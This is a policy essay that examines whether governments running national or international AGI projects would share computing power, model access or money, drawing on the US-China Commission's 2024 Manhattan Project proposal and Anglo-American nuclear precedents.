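# Benefit-Sharing Commitments in Proposals for National and International AGI Projects

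## What a government AGI project is and what it could share

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that would match or outperform people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Private companies, mostly in the United States and China, are trying to build it. Several proposals would have governments build it instead, alone or in groups. An AGI project here means an effort that one or more governments own, fund or direct. Many of the proposals include promises to outsiders, such as computing power for allies, use of the finished system, or money for the public, which researchers call benefit sharing. It is unclear whether governments would keep these promises, because a state that controls the most powerful technology of its day has strong reasons not to share it with other countries.

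How near AGI is depends partly on the definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, defines AGI as a hypothetical system that matches human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". If a government promised to share AGI on arrival, the promise would take effect on different dates under the two definitions, and someone would have to declare that AGI had arrived. "Frontier model" is easier to define. It means one of the most capable models existing at a given time. Because models lose that status as better ones appear, a promise of frontier access keeps its value only if the giver renews it with each generation.

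A current AI model is a network of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called the model's weights, until the model performs well. The result is essentially a file of numbers. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the file costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

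The alternative is hosted access, where the weights stay on the developer's computers and users send requests over the internet, either through a chat application or through an API, an interface that lets other software send the requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "hosted access" only for the chat application, but in both cases the developer can monitor, limit or stop the traffic, which is what matters for a promise of access.

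### Who builds it now, and who might

AI company executives currently decide which models to train, whom to sell them to and what to hold back. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, sees this as a departure from the development of nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications, in which the state played a large part. US oversight was limited when she wrote. President Biden's 2023 executive order had required companies to report safety tests of their largest models, but the next administration revoked it in January 2025.

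A state could take over AGI development in several ways. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists nationalising the existing developers, starting a separate government project, and forming a public-private partnership. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a less direct route through the Defense Production Act, an American law under which the president can oblige companies to accept defence contracts and can control the distribution of essential materials. Without nationalising any company, the government could use the Act to corner the supply of advanced chips and so prevent anyone outside the project from training a frontier model. She notes that it is contested whether the Act allows this without approval from Congress or the courts.

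Whether governments should control AI is also politically disputed. In June, Adam Thierer argued against it in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He lists wealth-sharing, safety and security among the reasons that he says people always give for central management of a powerful technology. In October, Ackerman called for state ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), arguing that oligarchs should not hold what he regards as a weapon of mass destruction.

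For benefit sharing, the main change would be in who controls foreign access. A government can already overrule a company that wants to serve foreign customers, but the company has revenue at stake and can lobby or sue. If the government owned the project outright, it would both make the sharing commitment and write the law, and it wouldn't have a company's commercial interest in keeping customers. A partnership with companies would preserve some of that interest. Involving several governments doesn't remove the problem, because the host state, the country whose territory and law the computers fall under, can physically cut off its partners however much they paid.

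*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares three possible builders: big technology companies, a national government, and a US-led group of allies. The companies have a serious legitimacy problem because they would make decisions for humanity with little guarantee of sharing the gains. A national project concentrates power, which the government could misuse to undermine democracy. An allied project raises fewer such worries if its members are accountable democracies, but it would be less secure than a national project, though more secure than a corporate one.

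### Three things to share, and how easily each comes back

The fullest account of what could be shared is *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. It sorts benefits into three categories, following the order in which AI is made: the resources used to build it, access to the resulting systems, and the financial proceeds. Each category includes some things that the giver can take back and others that it can't.

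Dennis and colleagues count computing power, data, technical talent and knowledge of training methods among the means to build AI. Computing power can be shared as hardware or as rented time on a cloud service (computers that users reach over the internet). Cloud access can be, in their words, "granted, adjusted, or withdrawn as needed". Once a country has bought and installed chips, the supplier can refuse further shipments but would struggle to get those chips back. That could change if manufacturers built adjustable controls into the hardware, an idea that Dennis and colleagues think needs much more research.

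Skills are harder still to take back. For example, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced an innovation lab in Nairobi as part of a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya, and neither could take back what people learned there. But a country can lose skills when trained people leave. Reportedly, only a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India stayed there in 2022. These resources also depend on one another, so a country that gets chips but has no engineers, or the reverse, has received much less than the announcement suggests.

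When a project shares use of its models, it matters whether it provides hosted access or the weights. A developer can end hosted access in minutes by refusing a customer's requests, and a US order of June 2026 cut off foreign access to two frontier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The provider can also restrict access without ending it. The essay *Sharing the AI Windfall*, written from an American point of view, describes several ways to do this: offering a model one to three generations behind the best, offering a narrow model for healthcare instead of a general one, filtering the answers, monitoring use in real time, or slowing the service down.

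*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls the release of model weights one-directional. A developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one, and after release it can no longer restrict access, monitor use or roll the model back. Websites that distribute models can delete their copies, which stops many casual users, but anyone who saved the file still has it.

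Weights are still an incomplete gift. Tse and colleagues note that running and adapting the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise. A government that holds the weights but rents its computers from the host state still depends on that state. Its copy also becomes outdated, and the giver need not send a newer one. A recipient with its own computers does, however, gain a minimum capability that nobody can take away.

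Sharing money is the least tested option. Governments could tax AI profits and increase foreign aid, or a public body could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. The Windfall Clause, an older proposal, would have companies pledge in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as a tangible fraction of world output. Recipients can spend cash on whatever they need, whether or not it relates to AI. A giver can't easily recover money that recipients have already spent, but it can stop giving, and givers have a poor record of keeping such commitments. Only five of 31 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns, with any excess to go to a non-profit, but when Dennis and colleagues wrote, the press was already reporting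 that it planned to abandon the arrangement to attract investors.

*Sharing the AI Windfall* adds a distinction between benefit-sharing and power-sharing that applies across resources, access and money. Benefit-sharing leaves the balance of power between giver and recipient roughly unchanged, while power-sharing shifts it. The essay acknowledges that the line is blurry, since even money begins to look like power if the sums are large and the giver can't revoke them. But the distinction helps explain why a state would rather promise hosted access than weights. The giver can end hosted access, so it gives up little power by offering it, and a cautious recipient would discount the promise for the same reason.

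### Four audiences

Dennis and colleagues define benefit sharing as widening *international* access to the benefits of AI. That suits their purpose, but a government AGI project also makes domestic promises, so their definition leaves out two of the four groups that could expect to benefit.

Partner governments are the obvious recipients abroad. *Sharing the AI Windfall* imagines an exchange in which allies get monitored use of unreleased American models and in return act within their own countries to stop weaponised AI from spreading. Domestic firms and researchers are another group, and they may find that the state has absorbed the chips or models they used to rely on. They could ask for something like the US National AI Research Resource, which provides computing power to academics. The host state's citizens pay for the project, and in return they may get cheap services, public goods such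 as medicines, or a dividend.

Countries outside the project and its partners have the least bargaining power. Partners have something to trade. The US, for example, needed Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea for its restrictions on chip sales to China because the supply chain runs through them. Domestic firms have engineers and lobbyists, and citizens of a democracy have votes. Most other countries have little that an AGI project needs and little say in the rules. Of seven recent AI governance initiatives outside the UN system, the G7 countries were party to all and 118 countries were party to none, according to a UN count cited by Dennis and colleagues.

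### Why a government would share

One view is that a government AGI project ought to share its benefits. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, meaning that they should actually receive goods or services. (Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, one of the companies to which the claim would apply.) They offer five arguments. First, human rights, such as the right to health, may come to require access to the technology. Second, sharing could do enormous good at a comparatively small cost. Third, place of birth unfairly shapes most of a person's prospects, and technology is a powerful way to change that. Fourth, every invention draws on a worldwide stock of knowledge that many people built and still sustain. Fifth, the rules of the world economy are unjust, so those who gain from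 them have a duty to help correct the injustice.

The arguments differ in how much sharing they justify. The one from human rights justifies sharing only until people have what they need for a decent life, as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept, and on one reading of those rights a state's first duty is to its own residents. One objection to the argument from knowledge comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that people who passively benefit from a public good don't normally owe payment for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI developers aren't passive, since they use public knowledge on an industrial scale to create commercial value. That is a good reply, but it supports a claim to some return and gives little basis for deciding how much.

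They also leave the method open. A government could meet the claim by giving direct access, working through intermediaries or redistributing money. Where a technology can do serious harm, they accept that some knowledge may have to stay restricted, with the benefit provided as tools or services instead. So the moral case doesn't by itself oblige an AGI project to share its model weights. It also seems to let a government cut off a country's access to a model, provided it sends something of comparable worth instead.

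Other motives are closer to self-interest. Dennis and colleagues sort the reasons for sharing into economic welfare, technological self-determination (a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology on its own terms) and geopolitics. The geopolitical reasons include market share, since subsidised access can draw customers to American systems before they adopt Chinese ones. The US Export-Import Bank has financed foreign purchases of American AI, though the total was small, at nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023. Legitimacy is another motive, because a project that makes decisions for everyone is easier to defend if everyone gets something from it.

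A country with a small AI industry may see little point in joining a safety agreement that restricts it, but access to benefits can give it a reason to join. Countries that expect a share of the benefits also have less reason to enter a risky race to develop AGI. However, sharing the technology itself can have the opposite effect. Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI competition in which it narrows the gap between countries, so that one that would have stayed out of the race decides it has a chance.

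### Why it would withhold

The reasons for withholding are theft, misuse and the loss of a lead, and they don't weigh equally against every kind of sharing.

The risk of theft is a reason to keep the weights in few places. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but it warns that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and that some remedies would take years. Hastings-Woodhouse uses this risk to argue for government involvement, citing a finding by the research organisation RAND that companies may be unable to stop well-resourced states without government help. Each partner that gets its own copy adds buildings and staff that must be secured. Hosted access mostly avoids this because partners can use the model without receiving the weights.

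Someone could misuse a shared system to help build a biological weapon, mount cyberattacks or run intrusive surveillance. Misuse is again harder to prevent when the weights are shared, because a user can retrain the model until its safeguards are gone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks as spreading "internationally and irreversibly" after a release. A provider of hosted access can filter answers and ban customers, which is an argument for supervising foreign users rather than excluding them. The strength of that argument depends on how well the supervision works, and people trying to get around safeguards still succeed fairly often.

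The risk of losing a lead is the broadest reason not to share. Chips lent to an ally can't be used to train the project's next model. Even hosted access gives something away through distillation, in which a weaker model learns by imitating a stronger one's outputs. Governments already act on this concern with export controls, laws that require a licence before listed goods, software or knowledge go to foreigners. Better security addresses the concern about theft, and good conduct the concern about misuse, but sharing with an ally that has both would still help it catch up. Dennis and colleagues expect sharing to be most contentious when AI capabilities matter most strategically, which is the situation an AGI project aims to create.

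### What to ask of a promise

How substantial a benefit-sharing promise is depends on what the project promises (the means to build AI, use of a model, or money), who would receive it, who can withdraw it, and what they would lose by doing so.

Dennis and colleagues warn that a country which plans around shared benefits and then loses them can end up more vulnerable than if it had never had them, and that a frontier state could exploit this by threatening to revoke access. But the harm to the recipient restrains the frontier state only if the frontier state would also be harmed. It would lose very little by cutting off a country with nothing to trade. If it cut off the Netherlands, it might have trouble getting its next generation of chips, because the Dutch company ASML controls the supply of the most advanced chip-making machines.

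## The US-China Commission's 2024 call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) called for a government programme to reach AGI first. Congress created the USCC as an advisory body in October 2000, and its 12 members study how trade with China affects American national security. According to the USCC's *2024 Annual Report to Congress*, its mandate is to report each year and to recommend laws or administrative action where appropriate. It cannot start an AGI project itself, so the recommendation has an effect only if Congress or the president acts on it.

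All 12 commissioners voted for the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Its executive summary lists the AGI project first among the ten most important of the report's 32 recommendations. Cleveland (2024), in *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*, presented the vote as a sign of strong bipartisan consensus on China. A vote on a whole report doesn't show that every commissioner cared about every part of it, but none objected to the AGI proposal strongly enough to vote no.

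### The recommendation, clause by clause

The commissioners asked Congress to set up and fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime US Army effort that built the first atomic bombs. They went on to describe something closer to a very large purchasing programme than a government laboratory. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea to his colleagues, told Axios (2025) that it would have to run through contracts with AI companies, and that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme had also relied on contracts with industry.

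In this sentence, "acquiring" could mean that the government owns the finished model's weights, buys the use of a company's model, or just makes sure that an American company gets there first. Each meaning affects who could share the result. A company that kept the weights could sell hosted access abroad unless the government stopped it, whereas a government that owned them would decide from the start whether to offer that access.

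The Commission attached two specific actions to its call. One is multiyear contracting authority, with funding, for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies "and others". Congress normally funds agencies a year at a time, and multiyear authority lets them commit to a supplier for longer. The Commission gave no sum, and Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters that it offered no specific investment strategies. It also did not say who would own what the money paid for. American procurement rules commonly let a contractor keep its inventions and give the government a licence to use them, so the companies might own much of the result unless Congress wrote different terms.

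The other action is a "DX rating" for items in the AI ecosystem. Under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the US government can rate an order, which requires the supplier to fill it before ordinary ones. DX is the higher of the two ratings, so DX orders also come before most other defence orders. The rating provides no money, although the trade outlet MeriTalk described it as giving AI programmes top funding and resources. If a company had fewer AI chips than its customers wanted, the AGI project would get its chips first, and a university, a hospital or a foreign buyer would wait. The recommendation would therefore probably reduce outsiders' access to the means of building AI while chips were scarce.

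The rating has no legal force over factories abroad, where the most advanced chips are made. The USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the report chapter containing the AGI proposal, notes that American companies such as Nvidia and AMD dominate chip design but that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the chips. The project would therefore depend on Taiwan for its hardware, but the commissioners proposed nothing for Taiwan in return.

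The Commission's definition of AGI sets two different thresholds in one sentence. It first requires only that a system match people in every area of thought, but then adds that it would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system could match ordinary people at everything years before it beat the best mathematician at mathematics and the best surgeon at surgical planning, so nobody could say for certain when the United States had won the race.

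### Where allies and the public appear

The Commission named no allies in its AGI recommendation and didn't mention the public, release, or sharing of any kind. Two pages later, in a recommendation on quantum technology, it proposed that the US government develop and commercialise the technology "unilaterally or with key international partners", and it called for a supply-chain plan under which the United States would lead "along with key allies and partners". It also asked for federal investment in quantum at every stage up to market deployment, whereas its AGI recommendation goes no further than acquiring AGI.

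The chapter's discussion of AI does mention allies, but mostly as partners in keeping technology from China, for example by applying export controls on chips alongside the United States. Chinese firms can also get around those controls through companies in allied countries. The commissioners cite a Wall Street Journal report about a company in Australia that set up a cloud service on advanced Nvidia chips, partly to process AI work for Chinese firms. Export controls didn't necessarily apply, because the chips never went to China.

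The USCC comes closest to describing a bargain over benefits when it remarks on foreign partners that want the most advanced chips. It observed that the US government seemed to be using several forms of leverage to persuade them to exclude Chinese entities, in effect offering technology to countries that keep it from China. The commissioners mentioned this as one of several limited ways to stop leaks, and they didn't extend the idea to the AGI project.

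In a short discussion of open and closed models, the Commission cites the argument that open models benefit society by widening access, and the reply that closed models make it easier to prevent abuse. It says the key distinction for competition with China is that developers can cut off access to closed models but not to open ones. OpenAI cut off China's access to its services in July 2024, which it couldn't have done with an open model. The Commission doesn't weigh China's gains from open models against those of other users.

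The commissioners assume that citizens will gain if the United States leads in AI. They expect the leading country to have higher productivity and new products, and they cite a McKinsey estimate that AI could add up to $4.4 trillion a year to the global economy. That estimate doesn't show how much would reach American households, let alone foreign ones, and the commissioners propose no way to distribute the gains, such as a tax, a dividend or a public shareholding.

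### Why a race makes sharing harder

The Commission promised outsiders nothing, so there are no outside recipients and no commitment that anyone could withdraw or face consequences for withdrawing. Only the contractors would receive a commitment they could enforce.

Congress or the executive branch could still decide to share the benefits, but the commissioners' reason for building the system would influence that decision. They believed that the first country to build it would gain power over the others. One of them, Jacob Helberg, told Martina and Tong that countries which are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. On that view, the project is valuable because of the gap between the United States and China, so anything that narrows the gap is a loss, even if it does others a great deal of good.

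This doesn't rule out all sharing. Hosted access for allies could help the United States compete with China by bringing in revenue, keeping customers away from Chinese models and strengthening a coalition. But access would depend on how useful a country was in that contest. Allies could lose it if they became less useful, and countries with nothing to trade would come last.

It's also unclear when it would become safe to share. Kuiken told his colleagues to assume that they could be surprised at any moment by how advanced China was, and not to count on the intelligence agencies to warn them. That may be sensible advice for a defence planner, but an official who took it seriously could never be confident that the lead was secure, even after winning the race to AGI, and so might never decide that it was safe to share.

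Helberg said that "China is racing towards AGI", but the USCC chapter gives that claim little support. The commissioners describe a 2017 state plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, heavy spending on chips, and about 50 Chinese companies developing models. They don't identify a Chinese programme to build AGI. If there was no such programme, the case for secrecy was weaker than they assumed, and announcing a race might have helped to start one. As Dennis and colleagues argue, a government that expects a share of a project's benefits has less reason to build a rival. The Commission didn't offer other governments a share. Five months earlier, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had proposed a government AGI project that included a role for allies.

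Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, cites the Commission's proposal as one of several signs that the analogy with nuclear weapons has come to dominate American thinking about AI. She finds the analogy helpful in one respect, because it draws attention to the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person. The US president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that others may then misuse. A centralised project wouldn't remove that danger, because the decision would pass from several executives to whoever ran the project. A president who could decide alone to deploy AGI could also decide alone who else might use it.

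Gibbons also quotes two experts who argue that nuclear weapons have no counterpart to the public release of a general, improvable and potentially transformative capability. This is probably the analogy's biggest gap for sharing. Nobody outside the armed forces had a use for an atomic bomb, so its builders could focus mainly on keeping it from others, though even they had a wartime agreement with Britain. AGI could be used by any clinic or tax office. An opinion article in Common Dreams adds that wartime secrecy suppressed dissent among the atomic scientists, and a secret AGI project might likewise silence the people best placed to argue for wider access.

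### Does a funding proposal need to settle distribution?

The best defence of the Commission is that it was recommending funding and could leave others to decide who benefits. Its mandate covers the security effects of trade with China, so it would be an odd body to design a dividend for American households or an aid programme for other countries. Congress would still have to pass a law and provide the money, and agencies would have to negotiate the contracts, and either could add terms on access. When Axios asked what the project would entail, Kuiken said the commissioners had "sort of left that to the executive branch". He was talking about how to build AGI, but the same answer could cover who gets to use it.

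That seems a fair account of the Commission's job, but a less convincing reason to expect anyone to take up the question in time. The first contracts would settle who owned the weights and whether the companies could serve foreign customers, and those terms are hard to renegotiate once companies have spent billions relying on them. A project under pressure to win would also have little reason to delay its contracts while officials argued about sharing.

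A later and more careful design by Hastings-Woodhouse, who cites the Commission's proposal, also lacks a benefit-sharing commitment. Its seven safety features for a US government project include channels for reporting dangerous capabilities, rules for pausing development, and a board with power to block the training of new models. The closest it comes to sharing benefits is international collaboration on ways to verify that countries are keeping an AI agreement, which would share a tool for enforcing limits.

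She does ask the project's leaders to plan from the beginning for the world after AGI, and to work out how to use a decisive advantage without violence and in a way that lets adversaries keep their sovereignty. A project could do this and still give nobody else access. Her subject is safety, so it is reasonable that she leaves out benefit-sharing, but a government could adopt all seven features and still have no policy on who benefits.

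### What Washington has done since

The Manhattan Project comparison spread quickly. Gibbons notes that the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. But the three main federal initiatives since then have not created the programme the Commission wanted.

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 and compared it with the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. He put the Department of Energy in charge of combining the government's scientific datasets with the national laboratories' supercomputers to train AI models that speed up research in fields such as biotechnology and nuclear fusion. The mission resembles an AGI project in that the government directs the AI development, but its goal is faster scientific discovery, not a system that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The order provides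 for partnerships with companies and universities, so some outside researchers can expect to take part. Other citizens would benefit indirectly, through the resulting discoveries, but the order gives neither them nor allied governments a right to use the models.

On September 29, 2026, executives from major AI companies met Trump at the White House and signed a voluntary accord. Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026) describes it as calling for stronger internal controls and reviews of AI models. These commitments concern how companies run themselves and leave development in private hands. Xinhua describes no commitments on access for the public or for other countries. Because the accord is voluntary, a company could presumably withdraw at the risk of some embarrassment and the president's displeasure.

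The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, but the US government now uses the term for any AI, including software that sorts an agency's mail. A federal body with "Super Intelligence" in its name is therefore not necessarily trying to build systems of that kind.

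The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4, is an example. The task force coordinates the federal government's existing AI work and its dealings with companies and other groups, and Trump gave it no mandate to build a model. ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) quotes him as saying it will keep America in the lead and "improve the lives, of all Americans". That is the closest any of the three initiatives comes to a promise to the public. But Trump didn't say what people would receive, or how, so nobody could show that he had broken the promise.

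The announcement does not mention foreign governments. According to Xinhua, the Force will coordinate the government's engagement with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure, and AI companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Force. The other officials Xinhua names come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and none of them is responsible for relations with allies.

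The Commission has since proposed ways to strengthen the government's ability to withhold technology. The USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) includes a proposal for a single economic statecraft agency that would combine the offices that license exports and enforce sanctions. The agency would be meant to stop China from evading American controls, but the same offices also decide what other foreigners may have.

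## Two nuclear precedents: the promise to Britain and Atoms for Peace

Aschenbrenner's plan borrows two models from nuclear history. For the closest allies, he pointed to the Quebec Agreement, under which the United States and Britain pooled their work on the atomic bomb. For a wider group, he pointed to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's offer of civilian nuclear technology to countries that accepted limits on its use. Other plans for AI coalitions also invoke Atoms for Peace. The United States stopped honouring its promise to Britain within three years. It delivered much of what Eisenhower offered, but had trouble controlling what recipients did with it.

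### What Roosevelt promised Churchill

Britain decided to build an atomic bomb before the United States did. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, President Roosevelt then proposed a joint project, but the British thought they were ahead and showed little enthusiasm. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's science adviser, disliked the idea of the work going to America. He wrote that however much he trusted his neighbour, he was "very much averse" to putting himself "completely at his mercy".

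A year later Britain couldn't spare the steel or the skilled men for even a pilot plant, and the Americans had become reluctant to let British scientists in. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, wanted to give information only to people who could use it to help win the war. According to the International Churchill Society (2013), Roosevelt's adviser Harry Hopkins told the British ambassador that officials who expected to return to big business also wanted to keep control of the commercial uses.

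Roosevelt and Churchill settled the dispute in August 1943 with the *Quebec Agreement* (1943). They agreed never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or pass on information about it without each other's consent. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work. American and British scientists working on the same part of the problem would exchange information fully, but for the design and operation of large plants, the committee would approve only exchanges that helped finish the bomb as soon as possible. So Britain got no general right to learn how to build a plutonium factory, which it wanted three years later.

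Churchill also gave up any claim to post-war industrial benefits beyond what the American president considered "fair and just and in harmony with the economic welfare of the world". This was the closest the wartime partners came to a benefit-sharing commitment, and it left the terms entirely to the president.

Roosevelt went further in September 1944 at Hyde Park, his home in New York State, where he and Churchill initialled an aide-mémoire, a short written record of their conversation. It provided that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes would continue after Japan's defeat until both governments agreed to end it, so on paper the United States couldn't withdraw alone. But Brown writes that Roosevelt never disclosed the document to any member of his government, and after he died in April 1945 the responsible officials had no authenticated text. Henry Stimson, the secretary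 of war, had to ask the British for a copy. Churchill enclosed a photograph, which a trusted officer had brought by air, with *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

The Americans honoured the consent clause during the war. Britain formally authorised the atomic bombings of Japan, as *Britain and Hiroshima* (2023) recounts. This hardly tested the promise, because Churchill had already rebuffed British officials who wanted to discuss the bomb's use with Washington.

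### How Congress ended the exchange

In November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. Britain then announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium and asked for American help. US officials hesitated to help build them in a country so exposed to attack in a future war. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, an internal State Department history by Arneson, reports that Truman told Prime Minister Attlee that "full and effective cooperation" covered only basic science. Attlee complained that the Americans cooperated readily on uranium supplies, which benefited them, but much less on information, which would benefit Britain.

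Congress then made the argument moot. A bill from Senator Brien McMahon moved the atomic programme from the army to a civilian commission, and early versions allowed some scientific exchange with other countries. While Congress was considering it, the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. According to Brown, the section on "dissemination" of information became one on "control" of information. The bill Truman signed in August 1946 allowed the death penalty for passing on restricted data, which included civilian data. The U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) still listed sharing industrial information "on a reciprocal basis" among its aims, but sharing could begin only after Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed, which it never did.

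The legislators who wrote the Act didn't know they were breaking a promise. *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the civilian commission, dates the disclosure to May 1947, when Dean Acheson of the State Department told the congressional atomic committee about the consent clause.

Churchill showed McMahon the Quebec Agreement in January 1952. According to Hansard (1954), the record of British parliamentary debates, Churchill told the House of Commons that McMahon had answered, "If we had seen this agreement there would have been no MacMahon Act." Churchill was repeating a private remark by a man who had since died, and using it to blame Attlee's government. But McMahon had also said publicly that nobody had told his committee about the agreements.

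It's less clear that he was right about what Congress would have done. When Senators Hickenlooper and Vandenberg learned of the consent clause in 1947, they were outraged that Britain had a veto over America's most powerful weapon. They suggested that Britain give up its share of Congolese uranium in return for financial aid. A Congress that knew about the promise in 1946 might have made an exception for Britain, but it might also have repudiated the agreement openly.

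The British had kept the secret just as closely, and most of Churchill's War Cabinet didn't know the terms. Hansard (1954) also records Churchill telling Parliament that because he couldn't reveal the agreement, the question of ratification "did not arise" in either country. Congress can pass a law that conflicts with an agreement a president made alone. It can do the same with a treaty, since American courts apply whichever of the two is later, but senators who had voted for a treaty would have known what they were overriding. In January 1947 all five members of the new commission told a British diplomat that, however Britain viewed its wartime cooperation, the Act forbade them to continue it.

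The breach did harm American interests. The same month, the British government secretly decided to build its own bomb. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, argued that Britain couldn't accept an American monopoly. Britain also had a useful asset in uranium ore. Under an interim deal, it received half of all newly available ore, and its stocks were growing while American plants ran short.

That shortage brought the Americans back to negotiate. In January 1948 the United States, Britain and Canada agreed a *modus vivendi*, an informal working arrangement. It gave the United States most of the ore and ended the Quebec Agreement, including the consent clause. In return, Britain got information exchange in nine areas, as far as each country's laws allowed. Britain had given up its strongest leverage for a promise that Congress had already limited. Arneson acknowledged that the Americans shared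 less than the British wanted and attributed this to the 1946 Act. In the State Department's *Record of the Meeting of the Joint Congressional Committee on Atomic Energy* (1949), Senator Millikin argued that the United States "held all the aces" and could get what it wanted from the British.

### What brought cooperation back

Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952, but the test alone didn't restore the partnership. American trust in British security was low after Klaus Fuchs, a senior physicist in the British programme, confessed in 1950 to passing bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. Congress relaxed the law in 1954, and the two countries signed a military agreement the next year. But the defence minister told Parliament in July 1956 that the agreement still excluded the design and manufacture of weapons (Hansard, 1956).

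The decisive change came in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and Americans felt vulnerable to Soviet missiles. Prime Minister Macmillan wrote to Eisenhower to propose pooling their efforts, and Eisenhower, who already thought the 1946 Act unfair to allies, agreed to seek a change in the law. A few weeks later Britain tested a hydrogen bomb.

In 1958 Congress allowed the government to share weapons data, but only with nations that had made "substantial progress" in the field (Lowry 2018). Britain was the only ally that qualified. This is an awkward precedent for allies who want a share of an AGI project, because the law reserved the most valuable knowledge for a country that had already done much of the work itself.

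The new commitment was weaker on paper than Roosevelt's. Under the UK Government's *Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence Purposes* (1958), the official British text, each country shares only what its laws allow and what it judges it can share without unreasonable risk to its own security. Neither may transfer a complete weapon to the other. At first, either could end the exchange of information after ten years, with a year's notice. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defense Purposes* (2024), which includes the latest amendments, either can now do so at any time with a year's notice.

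Yet this agreement has lasted 68 years, while the Hyde Park promise lasted less than two. Congress had passed the law that allowed the agreement and could review changes to it. Macmillan told Parliament that a 1959 amendment had to lie before Congress for sixty days (Hansard, 1959). Both countries also had something to exchange and a common enemy. If the United States withdrew, it would lose British information and materials as well as goodwill.

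Britain gave up some of its independence in exchange for this access. According to the London Review of Books' *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff*, the United States sent Britain detailed designs for many modern American hydrogen bombs and gained substantial power over British nuclear policy. The partnership also did not guarantee access to other technologies. In June 2026, the United States refused to exempt Britain from the order that cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

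### What Eisenhower offered everyone else

Eisenhower made a much broader offer while Britain was still waiting for weapons information. Speaking to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, he proposed that the nuclear powers contribute uranium and other nuclear material from their stockpiles to a new international agency. The agency would use it for medicine, agriculture and electricity generation, especially in places short of power. The nuclear powers would contribute "to the extent permitted by elementary prudence", which let each decide how much it could safely give.

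The 1946 Act blocked this kind of cooperation, so Congress replaced it in 1954. The new law let American companies own reactors and let the government sign cooperation agreements with other countries. A recipient had to guarantee that it wouldn't use what it received for weapons or any other military purpose, or pass it on without permission. The government also had to submit each agreement to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy before it took effect, so legislators knew what the president had promised.

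The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957 to promote peaceful uses of nuclear energy and run safeguards, the records and inspections used to check whether a country has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA never became the large store of uranium that Eisenhower had described. Suppliers mostly dealt directly with recipients, and the United States at first did many of its own inspections.

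Recipients got research reactors, fuel, training and much reactor science that had been secret. Bomb designs and the methods of enriching uranium (raising the share of the type that sustains a chain reaction) stayed secret. Governments weren't always so careful about what they released. At a 1955 UN conference in Geneva, scientists described the chemistry for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel, which is also a step towards a bomb.

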